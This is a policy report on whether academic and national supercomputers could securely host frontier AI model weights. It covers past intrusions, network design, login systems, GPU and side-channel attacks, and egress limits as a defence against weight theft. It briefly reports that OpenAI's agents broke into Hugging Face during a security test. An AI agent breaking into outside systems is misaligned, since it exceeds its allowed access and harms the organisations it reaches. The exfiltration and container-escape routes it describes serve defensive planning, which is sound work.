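Independent adversarial testing, which RAND expects from SL3 upward, is the most direct way to find out. Before receiving a real model, a host could place a decoy file of the same size inside the enclave and have testers try to steal it. The testers might start with an ordinary user's account, then try again with the access of an administrator or a maintenance contractor, which would show how much damage one dishonest or compromised person could do. The host could record which barriers failed, how long the staff took to notice, and how much of the file left the building.

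The amount an intruder could steal depends on both how quickly staff respond and how fast data can leave. At Fugaku, at least 70 hours passed between the start of the intrusion and the isolation of the intruder's route. With a working limit of 100 kilobytes per second, an intruder could have removed at most about 25 gigabytes in that time, or 2.5% of a one-terabyte model. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, the whole model would take about 13 minutes. A host with slow staff and a reliable limit could therefore lose less than one with excellent staff and no limit. A test would show whether the limit works, including when the testers control the computers behind it.

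Testing also has limits. A stolen decoy is clear proof of a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that this team did not succeed with the time and access it had. A hired team is likely to have the resources of an OC3 attacker at most, so its failure is weak evidence that the host could stop an OC4 operation. No ordinary contractor can reproduce an OC5 operation or spend years recruiting an employee. The host can save the testers much of the work a state would have to do by giving them its designs and source code and letting them assume that one barrier has already failed. Some of a state's capabilities will still go untested, and a developer deciding whether to hand over its weights would have to judge those without direct evidence.

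## Why is it hard to tighten security in open science?

According to Davenport, the University of Bath's policy for its high-performance computing (HPC) cluster was "No sensitive data on HPC." A center with that policy can tolerate some weak security because most of its files would be of little use to a spy. Once it accepts frontier weights, it has to restrict working habits that its users rely on.

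### Habits that conflict with security

British researchers usually start on a university machine and move up to regional and national ones. Davenport says heavy users and their research students get accounts on as many machines as they can. They use SSH keys because typing a password for every file transfer is tedious. The standard program for creating a key lets them leave the passphrase blank. A host could refuse such keys and accept logins only from laptops it manages, but its researchers would then lose the scripts that move their work between centers automatically.

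Long jobs delay security updates. To update a machine without killing jobs, staff hold new ones and wait for the running ones to finish, which Davenport says can take a week or more. Suppose every job lasts a week and the jobs finish at evenly spaced times. On average, half the machine sits idle during the wait, so each update loses three and a half days of computing. Monthly updates would take up about 12% of capacity. With a 48-hour limit on jobs, like the one at the Texas center, the loss falls to about 3%. Real schedulers reduce the loss by fitting short jobs into the gaps.

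Interrupting work for updates is less of an obstacle on a system that only runs a hosted model. Staff can stop the model, update the machine and reload the weights, and researchers lose little. A long fine-tuning run would be harder to interrupt, unless it saves its progress regularly.

Users also write and compile their own software, and much of it is unfinished. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) points out that manuals often put security settings in an "Advanced Configuration" section, which many how-to guides skip. Several users may run programs on the same node, and connections between those programs don't pass through a firewall at the edge of the network. The paper therefore argues that the center has to protect users' programs with controls outside the programs, instead of relying on each scientist to secure their own. A center hosting model weights would also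 have to protect the weights from the scientists' programs.

Managers may have little incentive to give up computing time for security. Large centers mostly publish figures about use, such as the Texas center's counts of users, projects and jobs. Publishing these figures doesn't prove that managers judge their staff by them, but an idle machine lowers the counts, and preventing a theft doesn't raise them.

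### The Science DMZ

Many research institutions deliberately route large scientific data sets around the campus firewall. They use a network design called the Science DMZ, named after the "demilitarized zone" that separates an organization's internal network from the internet. Engineers at ESnet, the US Energy Department's science network, developed the design, and *The Science DMZ* (Dart, Rotman and colleagues, 2013) explains why it bypasses the firewall.

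Most scientific transfers use TCP, a set of rules for sending data in small packets. If a packet goes missing, TCP assumes that the network is congested and slows down sharply. A standard formula gives the highest speed one transfer can reach:

maximum speed = (packet size ÷ round-trip time) × (1 ÷ √loss rate)

In 2012 a faulty router part on ESnet dropped one packet in 22,000. With 9,000-byte packets and a round trip of 50 milliseconds, the Mathis formula for TCP throughput gives a maximum of about 0.2 gigabits per second, or 2% of a 10-gigabit link's capacity. The same loss rate slows transfers more over longer distances because the round trip takes longer.

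Campus firewalls can cause packet loss. Many combine several slow processors, which works well for an office where thousands of people send email and open web pages. But a fast scientific transfer arrives in bursts that overflow the firewall's small memory, so the firewall drops packets. Firewalls can also slow traffic without dropping anything. At Pennsylvania State University, one firewall setting held transfers to about 50 megabits per second on a link that could carry 1,000. Turning the setting off made outgoing transfers nearly 12 times faster.

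In a Science DMZ, staff put dedicated machines called data transfer nodes near the edge of the campus network, outside the main firewall. These nodes run only transfer and testing software, with no email or web browsing. A router in front of them applies access control lists, rules that set which outside addresses may connect and by which channels. At a supercomputing center, the transfer nodes usually connect directly to the storage that the compute nodes share.

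Transferring data through a firewall can be much slower than using a dedicated transfer node. Scientists at the US weather agency NOAA were receiving data from Berkeley Lab's supercomputing center at one to two megabytes per second through their firewall. With a dedicated transfer node, they reached about 395 megabytes per second. A one-terabyte weight file would take 6 to 12 days to transfer at the old speed and 42 minutes at the new one.

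This design gives up content inspection, so the router checks a connection's address and channel but not whether the file is a climate simulation or a stolen model. An intruder who controls an approved collaborator's server could therefore send data to it without breaking the router's rules. Dart and colleagues argue that a conventional firewall would add very little, because its administrator would normally approve the same transfers by address and channel.

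Abhinit, Addleman and colleagues (2022) wrote *Science DMZ* for security chiefs who doubted the network design of that name. They say firewalls that can inspect traffic at the network's speeds are too expensive for most research budgets, and recommend access control lists and software that watches for unusual traffic. That software mostly raises alarms. They advise caution about letting routers block traffic automatically, since a false alarm could interrupt many people's work. They consider a terabyte an hour a reasonable speed for a 10-gigabit Science DMZ. At that speed, an attacker could copy a model's weights before anyone read an alarm raised at night.

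ESnet's *The Science DMZ Architecture and Security* still describes the design as accepted best practice, and it is a sensible compromise for data that scientists intend to share. Some institutions have adapted it for confidential data. Berkeley Lab's *Medical Science DMZ* describes a version that adds physical, administrative and technical safeguards for large medical data sets. Weights, however, don't need to move quickly once the host has received them. The simplest solution is to keep them off the Science DMZ, including any storage its transfer nodes can reach, and put a strict egress limit on the enclave that holds them.

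### How much friction do users accept?

There is little direct evidence on how much security measures slow down supercomputer users. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) draws on six months of fieldwork with people who used or ran the machines at Berkeley Lab's center, including 26 interviews with 15 people: four scientists, seven engineers who supported scientists, and four facility staff. The interviews were about time, not security. The study is a useful model for investigating friction, but it can't show how many hours users lose to a second login step or how many would leave because of it.

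For the draft report *Cybersecurity for Research* (LaSalle, Howell and Martinez, 2023), NIST consulted more than 20 research institutions, held a discussion session and invited written comments. Indiana University's summary of the findings lists a lack of security awareness among researchers and a "culture clash" between them and security staff. Most respondents were already interested in research security, so the consultation identifies common complaints but not how widespread they are.

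Cluster users at Bath accepted a single interruption, but the case doesn't show whether they would have accepted a lasting change to how they work. On the day the university told them to change their main passwords, Davenport dealt with one unhappy user and considered this a good result. He may not have heard every complaint, because the university also opened its help desk on Friday night and Saturday. A colleague at a regional supercomputer had suggested disabling all SSH keys as well, which Davenport noted would cause "significant user friction." The next morning a senior manager approved a message to users that left SSH keys out.

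More centers now require a second proof of identity at login, and this change is lasting. Kyoto University's decision after the Fugaku break-in shows how quickly a center can respond to a scare elsewhere, but it doesn't show how researchers felt about the decision.

Good planning can reduce the friction. *Institutionalizing Best Practices in Research Computing* (2026) recommends clear communication and fixed times for updates, so researchers can plan around them. Bath's new system has two sets of head nodes, the machines that users and administrators work through, so staff can update one set while the other keeps running. Both measures change only maintenance, which users notice less than a ban on their own code or a wait for someone to approve their results.

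### Who can order a shutdown?

Davenport, a mathematics professor, decided to cut the Bath cluster's outgoing connections. He was the lead academic for high-performance computing, a role he says was "not in any chart." When he recommended against making all 25,000 university users change their passwords, the deputy director of technology told him the decision was his to make. He also chaired the meeting that decided how to bring the cluster back.

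Senior leaders had little part in these decisions. The pro-vice-chancellor for research heard a rumor a week after Bath received the first warning and asked for an update. Two days later he told Davenport that the university's executive would need a formal paper. The chief executive was "pretty angry" about how little senior leaders had been told. Davenport thinks the improvised team worked very well, and it did act quickly. But it depended on one professor who happened to understand SSH and was willing to depart from standard practice.

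This case comes from one British university, but informal authority fits how universities work. LaSalle and colleagues write that top-down management of security, which works in many companies and agencies, "does not translate well" to higher education. Departments and research groups have their own projects, equipment and ways of working, so a central security office can't simply give them all the same orders. Matthew Williams, head of information security at the University of Cincinnati, says in EdTech Magazine's *The Importance of Cybersecurity in University Research Projects* (2023) that using the same controls everywhere would bring the university "to a screeching halt."

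A weights host could avoid much of this conflict by setting separate rules for the enclave. The host and the developer would name the people who can disconnect it at any hour without first consulting a professor or committee. Restarting it should require more approval than disconnecting it. Bath restarted its cluster without knowing how the intruders had gained administrator control. That may be an acceptable risk for open research, but a host that did the same would risk weights it cannot replace or recall.

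### What the research-security rules require

In January 2021 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which directed federal agencies to require a research security program at any institution that receives at least $50 million a year in federal research funding. Under guidelines from July 2024, these programs cover cybersecurity, security during foreign travel, research security training and export control training. According to CRA's *OSTP Releases Research Security Memo to Research Agencies; Begins Implementation Timeline* (2024), the guidelines apply to universities and federally funded research centers, so they also apply to national laboratories that operate as such centers.

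The cybersecurity part has taken the longest. EDUCAUSE Review's *Cautious Optimism on OSTP Research Cybersecurity Requirements* describes an earlier draft that would essentially have applied the government's guidelines for federal contract information to university research. The 2024 guidelines instead required programs "consistent with" the final version of the report by LaSalle and colleagues, within a year of its publication. That report collects findings and resources but sets no requirements. In March 2026, NIST's website still listed only the report's 2023 draft.

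EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026) describes an attempt to fill the gap. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, worked with the Federal Demonstration Partnership, which brings together research institutions and funding agencies. The two groups propose that each institution write a security plan, review it at least every three years, and consider how to use 14 controls chosen by NSF. Professors applying for grants would confirm that they and their teams understand their duties under the plan. The interagency body working on the rules included these practices in its recommendations, but as of November 25, 2026, universities were still waiting for the final requirements.

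Agencies' different timetables add to the confusion. BakerHostetler's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* explains that institutions have up to 18 months to comply after each agency's policy takes effect, so deadlines could run from mid-2026 into 2027. A university could also be sued for a false certification.

The proposals will add little protection for weights, even if they become binding. The fourteen controls might fix basic weaknesses in ordinary research systems, but they are far below SL4. Even the 110 requirements for controlled unclassified information are inadequate against a state attacker.

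Rules about people and partnerships have advanced faster. NDSU's *Federal Implementation of Research Security Policies* reports that the Energy Department, NSF and two other agencies already require research security training, and that NSF began checking proposals and awards for undisclosed foreign ties in October 2025. In August 2026, the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, ordered 30 universities to audit their partnerships with listed foreign organizations, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Orders Research Partner Audits From 30 Universities*. The audits led to more than 80 actions to end relationships, according to the official release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. The department praised the University of Texas at Austin, which runs the Texas supercomputing center, but the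 audits covered partnerships, so the praise is not evidence that the university's computers are secure.

European governments have also relied on advice. Britain published its Trusted Research guidance in 2019, and EU member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024.

### The case for openness

US policy has long treated open research as a strength. A Reagan administration directive, still in force, keeps the results of fundamental research (basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish) as unrestricted as possible. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* describes the policy's premise that openness gives the United States a strategic advantage, and explains how recent security measures have put it under pressure.

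Scientists check each other's results by repeating the work, which is difficult if they can't get the data, the code or time on the machine. Openness also helps centers attract people. Many users are students, who might struggle to finish a thesis if every program needed security approval. Some later become the experts that secure facilities need to hire.

Secrecy can also weaken security. In 2020 a closed working group kept news of the attacks to itself, so universities outside it had less warning. EDUCAUSE and its partner finished their security practices in February 2026 but waited until October to publish them at the request of federal agencies. Many universities that could have used the advice went without it for those eight months.

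People who favor stricter security can accept most of this. A center can share warnings and publish its security practices while restricting access to the weights. LaSalle and colleagues acknowledge that foreign states have spied on university research, so openness also has risks. The tradition of open research protects work that scientists intend to publish, but a developer shares closed weights on the condition that nobody publishes them. Restricting one enclave need not change how thousands of other people use the center.

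This reply is convincing about where to keep the weights but less so about the research done on them. Only people with access to the enclave could repeat an experiment there, and the developer might want to review results before publication. But outsiders can't repeat experiments at all when a developer keeps the weights to itself or retires the model. If the host preserved a fixed version and admitted rival research groups, the work would be easier to check than it is now, though still harder than work on an open model.

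## How secure are the new national AI research machines?

Governments now provide large computers for AI research, and a copy of a frontier model could easily end up on one. Britain's Isambard-AI is a single supercomputer whose operators have published much of its security design. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a program that connects researchers with machines from many providers. Europe's AI Factories are a network of public computing centers, each with its own host.

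### How users get into Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI has 5,280 Nvidia superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU. The University of Bristol's Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs it. The government's science department allocates most of the machine's time, and the university gets 5% (Williams, *The Isambards*, 2025). The machine's designers wanted protection against "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage" (*Isambard-AI*, 2024). They therefore planned for state-backed attackers from the start, which is unusual for an academic machine.

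The design follows an approach called zero trust, in which a system keeps checking who is asking for what, even when a request comes from inside its own network. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, explain how they applied it, using the zones that NIST recommends for supercomputers. A researcher gets in as follows:

1. A funding body approves a project, and BriCS sets up its computing allowance. The lead researcher invites each member of the team and confirms that the right person has accepted.
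2. The researcher runs a small program called Clifton on a laptop, which opens the BriCS portal in a web browser.
3. The portal passes the researcher to MyAccessID, a service that links university login systems, and from there to the login page of the researcher's own university. BriCS never receives the password.
4. BriCS checks which projects list this person, then signs an SSH certificate. This is a small file that vouches for the researcher's SSH key for the next 12 hours.
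5. The laptop connects to a bastion host, a stripped-down machine between the internet and the supercomputer, which forwards the connection to a login node. The researcher has a separate account for each project.

The researcher has to repeat the browser login every day. BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* also bans sessions that stay open after the user disconnects, because they would outlast the certificate, and forbids AI agents from getting around the time limit.

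Administrators log in by a different route. According to *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024), their accounts are in Amazon's cloud, and they connect through an encrypted private network. Each role gives access only to the systems the job requires. The Isambard Team's *New Starter Guide* tells new staff to collect two physical security keys, one a spare, and explains that their permissions change as they move between projects.

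### Which of the earlier thefts would this have stopped?

Stakkato and the Oslo intruder recorded passwords that people typed on shared research machines. That method would not have captured a password to Isambard-AI, because users type theirs only on their own university's web page. But if a researcher logged in from Isambard-AI to another center that still accepts passwords, an altered SSH program on Isambard-AI could record that password.

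The certificates would also have made most stolen SSH keys useless. The Fugaku intruder took 233 private keys that had no passphrase. If one of them had belonged to an Isambard-AI user, the thief would still have needed a current certificate. Every certificate expires within 12 hours, and the thief could have gotten a new one only by logging in as that user at the user's university. BriCS therefore doesn't have to learn of a theft at another center and cancel the key in time.

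An intruder who controls the researcher's laptop has an easier task. Clifton saves the certificate in the same folder as the private key, so the intruder can copy both and use them until the certificate expires. The certificate lasts twelve hours, which is plenty of time for a theft. In April 2024 the center had 10-gigabit internet connections and planned to move to 100-gigabit ones, which can transfer a terabyte in 80 seconds. An intruder who stays on the laptop can also wait for the researcher to log in again the next day.

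Relying on other universities' login systems creates another weakness. If a state breaks into one of those systems, it may be able to log in as any Isambard-AI user from that university, with an identity that looks valid to BriCS. A second proof of identity helps only if the intruder can't fake that too. Williams and Alam wrote in 2024 that every service would require a second proof, but BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* states only that users "may" have to set one up with BriCS in addition to their university login.

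The design does not protect the login nodes against unknown software flaws, the kind Davenport suspects let the intruders take control at Bath in 2020. Users still share those nodes and run their own programs on them, so an intruder with an ordinary account could exploit such a flaw to become an administrator of the node without using the administrators' separate entrance.

BriCS may be better placed than Oslo or Bath to notice this and respond. The Oslo intruder tampered with logs on the machine itself. BriCS planned to send logs from every system to an off-site security center, where an intruder on the supercomputer could not easily alter them. The logs would also feed a university monitoring system with a "network kill switch," whereas Bath had to improvise its shutdown. But these were plans in 2024, and the switch would protect the weights only if a person or an automated system triggered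 it within minutes.

The administrators' laptops are another possible way in. The starter guide tells new staff to request extra rights on their laptops to install Homebrew, a tool for downloading open-source software, and to drop those rights afterward. This is ordinary practice for engineers, but a compromised program on an administrator's laptop could act while the administrator is logged in, even if nobody has stolen the security keys.

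### Separating projects inside the machine

Once users are inside, the center has to keep their projects apart. An ordinary firewall can't do this alone, because traffic on Isambard-AI's high-speed network, Slingshot, bypasses the operating system.

Slingshot separates traffic by giving each group of programs a numerical label, and its switches deliver data only between programs with the same label. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in this system. Many AI services run in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs, and Kubernetes is the standard software for managing them. By default, containers on the same node share access to its network hardware, so Slingshot cannot distinguish one project's containers from another's. The researchers used a modified version of the network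 software that ties each label to an identifier set outside the container, so a program inside can't change the identifier to join another project's traffic.

They tried this on a group of nodes they had reserved from normal use, and they write that making it a regular service needs further development. So it should not count as protection that every Isambard-AI user already has.

One of the two test cases from Watson and colleagues is close to what a center hosting frontier weights would do. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute use Isambard-AI, and Watson and colleagues built a service that keeps a model loaded and lets many users send it requests through one address. They wanted isolation partly for security and partly to make experiments repeatable. A center that offered such a service would still have to stop administrators, and any user code running near the model, from copying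 the weights.

### An enclave for medical data

The other test case is FRIDGE, a system for analyzing medical records on national supercomputers. Hospitals and universities normally keep such records in a trusted research environment, a closed system where approved researchers can work on data but staff must check anything they take out. These environments rarely have enough computing power for AI. Supercomputers do, but Madge describes them in *FRIDGE* as shared and public, with few controls on data going in or out.

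FRIDGE extends the closed environment into the supercomputer. In the arrangement O'Reilly (2026) presents in *FRIDGE*, Bristol cuts off a group of computers from the internet and the rest of the machine, then hands control of them to an outside organization such as the Alan Turing Institute. That organization sets them up as part of its own environment, connected through an encrypted tunnel. Researchers submit jobs, which run from an approved store of containers, and collect the results through the same controlled route.

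The Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides the work between the supercomputing center and the outside organization using it. The center provides the hardware, the network and the isolation, while the outside organization approves researchers, manages the data and checks the results before release. For frontier weights, the developer or a government institute could act as the outside organization and decide who uses the model and what leaves the system, while Bristol ran the hardware. That would be much better than putting the weights in an ordinary project account.

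O'Reilly acknowledges that Bristol's staff could still look inside the enclave if they chose to break the agreement, and he says FRIDGE "may not be sufficient for highly sensitive data." For medical records, a contract and professional discipline may be reasonable protection against a curious administrator, but they are much weaker against an administrator recruited by a foreign service or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. A follow-on project, TRUSTEE, would add confidential computing to keep the host's staff out. In February 2026, its tasks still included evaluating whether current processors and GPUs could do this.

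FRIDGE's tunnel also connects the enclave to another institution, so the enclave is not air-gapped. An attacker who breaks into that institution's environment may be able to send jobs into the enclave. DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* describes plans to connect environments at the Turing Institute and King's College London to the Bristol and Cambridge machines for heart, breast cancer and brain imaging studies. These studies will test whether the arrangement works with real researchers, but not whether it can stop a state attacker.

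### What Bristol promises

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* are a poor fit for frontier weights. They bar work above OFFICIAL, the lowest of Britain's three security classifications. Users may handle information marked OFFICIAL SENSITIVE, but they must apply the extra controls themselves. BriCS's *Shared Responsibility Model* likewise makes users responsible for protecting their data and watching for security incidents, but a visiting scientist can't realistically watch for a foreign intelligence service.

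The university's liability is limited to £1,000 in most cases. The terms also forbid commercial use and require users to share useful results with the public, so a developer that wanted to review findings before publication would need to negotiate. Other standard terms would help protect the weights. The university makes no backups of users' data, which removes one source of stray copies. It can also stop or slow any transfer, but only if staff notice it, so this power does not replace a fixed egress limit.

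A developer would presumably sign a separate contract with stricter terms. The standard terms still matter because they describe the service BriCS designed its routines for.

### NAIRR

The National Science Foundation launched NAIRR in January 2024 as a pilot due to end in January 2026. On September 1, 2026, the foundation made it more permanent by announcing an operations center. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center for $35 million over five years. The pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and models.

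The computing comes from federal agencies, universities and companies. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reports that 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners are supporting the pilot, and GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners. A developer can take part without moving its model weights by giving researchers credits to use its models through an API.

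NAIRR therefore has no single level of security. A copy of the weights would have to sit with one provider and would be protected by that provider's building, staff and network. The $35 million award will not pay for a secure machine, because it covers operations and coordination but not infrastructure, according to GrantExec's grants listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The award comes to $7 million a year, compared with more than $400 million for the project that includes the new Texas supercomputer.

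The operations center will also build one national portal where researchers can find and use the resources. If one login gives access to many providers, a stolen account becomes more valuable to an attacker. A host could reduce this risk by keeping the system that stores model weights off the portal.

Users gain access to NAIRR by applying for computing time. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post on a commercial blog, describes a monthly allocation cycle. Choosing good projects does not involve investigating the people who will work on them, so a provider with frontier weights would have to investigate them itself.

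The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department led NAIRR Secure, a track of the 2024 pilot for research on sensitive data. It is the part of the program closest to what a weights host would need, but like FRIDGE, it started from the need to protect privacy. Neither Bruch nor NSF's announcement of the operations center mentions the track, so its current status is unclear from these sources.

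### Europe's AI Factories

EuroHPC JU, through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, reports 19 AI Factories in 16 countries and an investment of €2.6 billion. Pelegrin (2026) expects the largest to have around 25,000 advanced AI processors each, nearly five times as many as Isambard-AI. He describes the network as "an open environment to AI developers."

The AI Factories are meant for companies as well as scientists. LUMI, the Finnish machine, is one that offers startups and established businesses computing time and expert help. According to its guidance, EuroHPC JU provides time free under its access calls and includes countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Stoehr, in slides for prospective users in Austria, lists a "playground" for small trials, a fast lane for projects under 50,000 GPU hours and a track for larger ones.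 The aim is to give access within 2 to 10 days after an eligibility check. That speed appeals to startups but leaves no time to investigate individual users in depth.

Longer reviews have mostly covered matters other than security. At Leonardo, the Italian machine, reviewers judged proposals on scientific merit and technical suitability, according to *LEONARDO* (2023). A project backed by a foreign intelligence service could meet those criteria.

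The centers also face pressure to share their hardware more widely. *AI Factories* (2025) argues that they should not split their expensive GPUs into separate pools for supercomputing and cloud services, because some would sit idle, and that both kinds of user should have access to the same data and model catalog. Sharing is a sensible use of public money and suits open models, but a weights enclave would have to keep its GPUs, storage and catalog separate even when nobody was using them.

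Security terms can differ between centers, and each call for applications has its own conditions. At TGCC, a French public computing center, CEA reserves the right to log users' connections and the size and type of files they store or exchange, and it binds staff who read these logs to strict confidentiality. Such logs could help investigators reconstruct a theft. A developer would have to check the terms of the specific call and center, because the AI Factory name doesn't show how well the weights would be protected.

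The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, also requires the organizations it covers to manage cybersecurity risks and to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Whether it covers a hosting center may depend on the center's legal form and on national law, since each country can decide whether to include educational institutions. Fast warnings would help other centers, which in 2020 heard about the attacks largely through private contacts, but they couldn't undo the theft of a weight file.

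### The three compared

| | Isambard-AI | NAIRR | AI Factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| User screening | Funders review projects; project leaders confirm members' identities | Researchers apply for computing time; further checks depend on the provider | Eligibility check, with some access in 2 to 10 days |
| Tenant separation | Separate project accounts but shared login nodes; stronger network separation on trial | Depends on the provider | Depends on the center |
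| Isolation from the internet | Ordinary users connect over the internet; FRIDGE would isolate part of the machine | Depends on the provider | Depends on the center |
| Cleared staff | The starter guide mentions no vetting | The launch announcements give no information | Unclear |
| Outside testing | Penetration testing was "work in progress" in April 2024 | The launch announcements give no information | Unclear |

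A protection may exist even where the table has a gap. A starter guide wouldn't normally cover hiring policy, and few centers would describe their staff checks in a press release. The Bristol entry on testing dates from weeks after the first part of the machine arrived, so it is little guide to what testers have done since.

Isambard-AI's login system is better than the password and key systems that earlier intruders defeated. Together with the separate route for administrators, it plausibly brings the standard service to about SL2. The service does not reach SL3, because users run their own code on shared nodes and are responsible for protecting their own files. An enclave like FRIDGE could get closer to SL3, but its developers don't claim it is ready for highly sensitive data.

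Bristol's login instructions, its acceptable use policy and NSF's announcement don't mention hosting closed frontier weights or claim any of RAND's security levels. Watson and colleagues run their model service with tools that work with public collections of open models, which suggests that the service uses an open model but doesn't rule out a closed one. A developer and a host might also keep an agreement to host closed weights confidential. It remains unclear whether the AI Factories host such weights.

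## Can visitors run code near the weights without taking them?

The national AI machines let users run their own programs, as supercomputers always have. White-box research depends on the same freedom, but to record or change an activation, the visitor's program has to attach to the model while it runs. The usual tools for this also let the program read the weights, so a visitor who uses them doesn't need to break in. In 2024 RAND observed that popular software for interpretability research provides full access to the weights, so it satisfies none of the arrangements that RAND recommends from SL3 upward.

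Malicious code can also come from an honest visitor. A state that has taken over a researcher's laptop can submit programs in the researcher's name. Research code also contains much software written by other people. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, in which someone planted a malicious component among the outside software that PyTorch relies on. A scientist with a clean record could bring such code into an enclave without knowing it.

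### Getting around the barriers

A host can put the visitor's program in its own container or on its own node and let it communicate with the model through a narrow connection. The program then has to defeat a barrier to reach the weights. Some weak points are known from ordinary supercomputers, such as storage that every node can read and data that one job leaves in GPU memory for the next. Guo and Tomlinson also point to flaws in the software that assigns work to machines, and to breakout attacks, in which a program escapes from its container into the server underneath.

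In 2026 researchers showed that a program can also escape through the GPU. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that corrupts the GPU's records of where it stores data. The attacker can then read or change anything in the GPU's memory and extend the attack to the rest of the machine. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports on two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. The researchers used GeForge on a consumer graphics card to gain full control of the computer, and said both attacks could do the same with a professional card. The data center GPUs a host would use have a different type of memory, so these attacks may not work on them. But a host can't assume the GPU will keep two programs apart just because the operating system does.

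A program can also learn secrets through a side channel, a measurable property of a computer such as its timing, power use or radio emissions. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPUs, lists known side channels and weaknesses in the feature that divides one GPU among several users. Most attacks that exploit these assume the attacker has direct use of the same GPU as the victim. At a research host, any visitor whose program runs on the same GPU as the model would have that access.

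SL3 calls for dedicated machines, and a large center can set them aside for one copy of the model. If a running copy takes 32 GPUs, it uses less than 1% of the 4,000 at the Texas center. Ten teams with a copy each would use 8%, and each team's GPUs would sit idle whenever it wasn't using the model. Dedicated nodes keep visitors from spying on each other and keep the center's other users away from the weights, but they don't protect the weights from a visitor whose own program runs on the same node as the model.

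### How quickly the weights could leave

None of these barriers is certain to hold, so a host also needs to limit how fast data can leave. The time a thief needs to copy out the weights is the size of the file divided by the outgoing speed.

| Outgoing speed | Time to remove 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, a common research connection | 13 minutes |
| About 5 gigabits per second, the average implied by the Tianjin seller's claim of 10 petabytes in six months | 26 minutes |
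| 1 gigabyte per day | 1,000 days |
| 50 gigabytes per year, or 5% of the file (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example for SL3) | 285 years |

The first two speeds leave the staff almost no time to respond. At one gigabyte a day, they would have almost three years, and the model would probably be outdated before the thief had copied all of it.

These times overstate the protection, because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises defenders to assume that a copy with only four bits per weight would still work well, and that a quarter of some models might provide dangerous capabilities. Together, those assumptions reduce a one-terabyte model stored at one byte per weight to 125 gigabytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of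 ability, but a larger model lost more, and they did not fully test any model near frontier size. RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, its SL4 example gives two years of protection instead of 20, and a host would have to cut the limit to 5 gigabytes a year to restore the 20 years.

Individual quotas can add up to far more than a host intends. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get one gigabyte of output a month, with no more than about 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1% a year. A spy is unlikely to control all 50 accounts, but an intruder who controls the server that counts the quotas would not need to. The host therefore needs a limit on the enclave's total output, enforced by hardware such as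 a cable that can't carry data faster than that limit.

The limit also has to cover routes other than the network cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) collects experiments on sending data out of computers by radio, sound, vibration and power lines. In one, ordinary memory chips transmitted 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. Sending a terabyte at that speed would take two and a half years, and the thief would need a receiver nearby the whole time. MIRI estimates that shielding, jamming and inspections could hold such channels to a few kilobits per second, using equipment that costs less than 1% as much as the computers. At five kilobits per second, a terabyte would take about 50 years.

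The MIRI estimate comes from a three-week study of a different problem, in which the suspect is the data center's owner, who loses everything if caught once. A spy who already has the weights may not mind getting caught. Even so, the data rates suggest that a host should worry about an unmonitored cable or a smuggled drive before radio signals.

A hosted model running as an agent can itself reach outside systems. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

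### How much research fits through the limit

A limit on how much data visitors can take out may block legitimate research as well as theft of the weights. Developers of closed models rarely publish the dimensions that determine the size of research results, so this example uses invented but plausible ones. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. A researcher studies how the model handles a 1,000-token prompt.

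Three results in the table need explaining. A probe is a simple detector that researchers train on activations, for instance to recognize when a model is lying. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that sorts activations into recognizable concepts. A gradient can measure the effect of changing each activation, which makes it as large as the activations, or of changing each weight, which makes it as large as the model.

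| Result | Size | Time to leave at 1 GB per day | Time to leave at 50 GB per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer of 1,000 tokens | 4 KB | Under a second | 3 seconds |
| One layer's activations for the last token, or a finished probe | 20 KB | 2 seconds | 13 seconds |
| One layer's activations for the whole prompt | 20 MB | 29 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Every layer's activations for the whole prompt | 2 GB | 2 days | 15 days |
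| Finished sparse autoencoder with a million concepts | 40 GB | 40 days | 10 months |
| Gradient for every weight | 2 TB | 5.5 years | 40 years |
| One layer's activations for a billion tokens | 20 TB | 55 years | 400 years |

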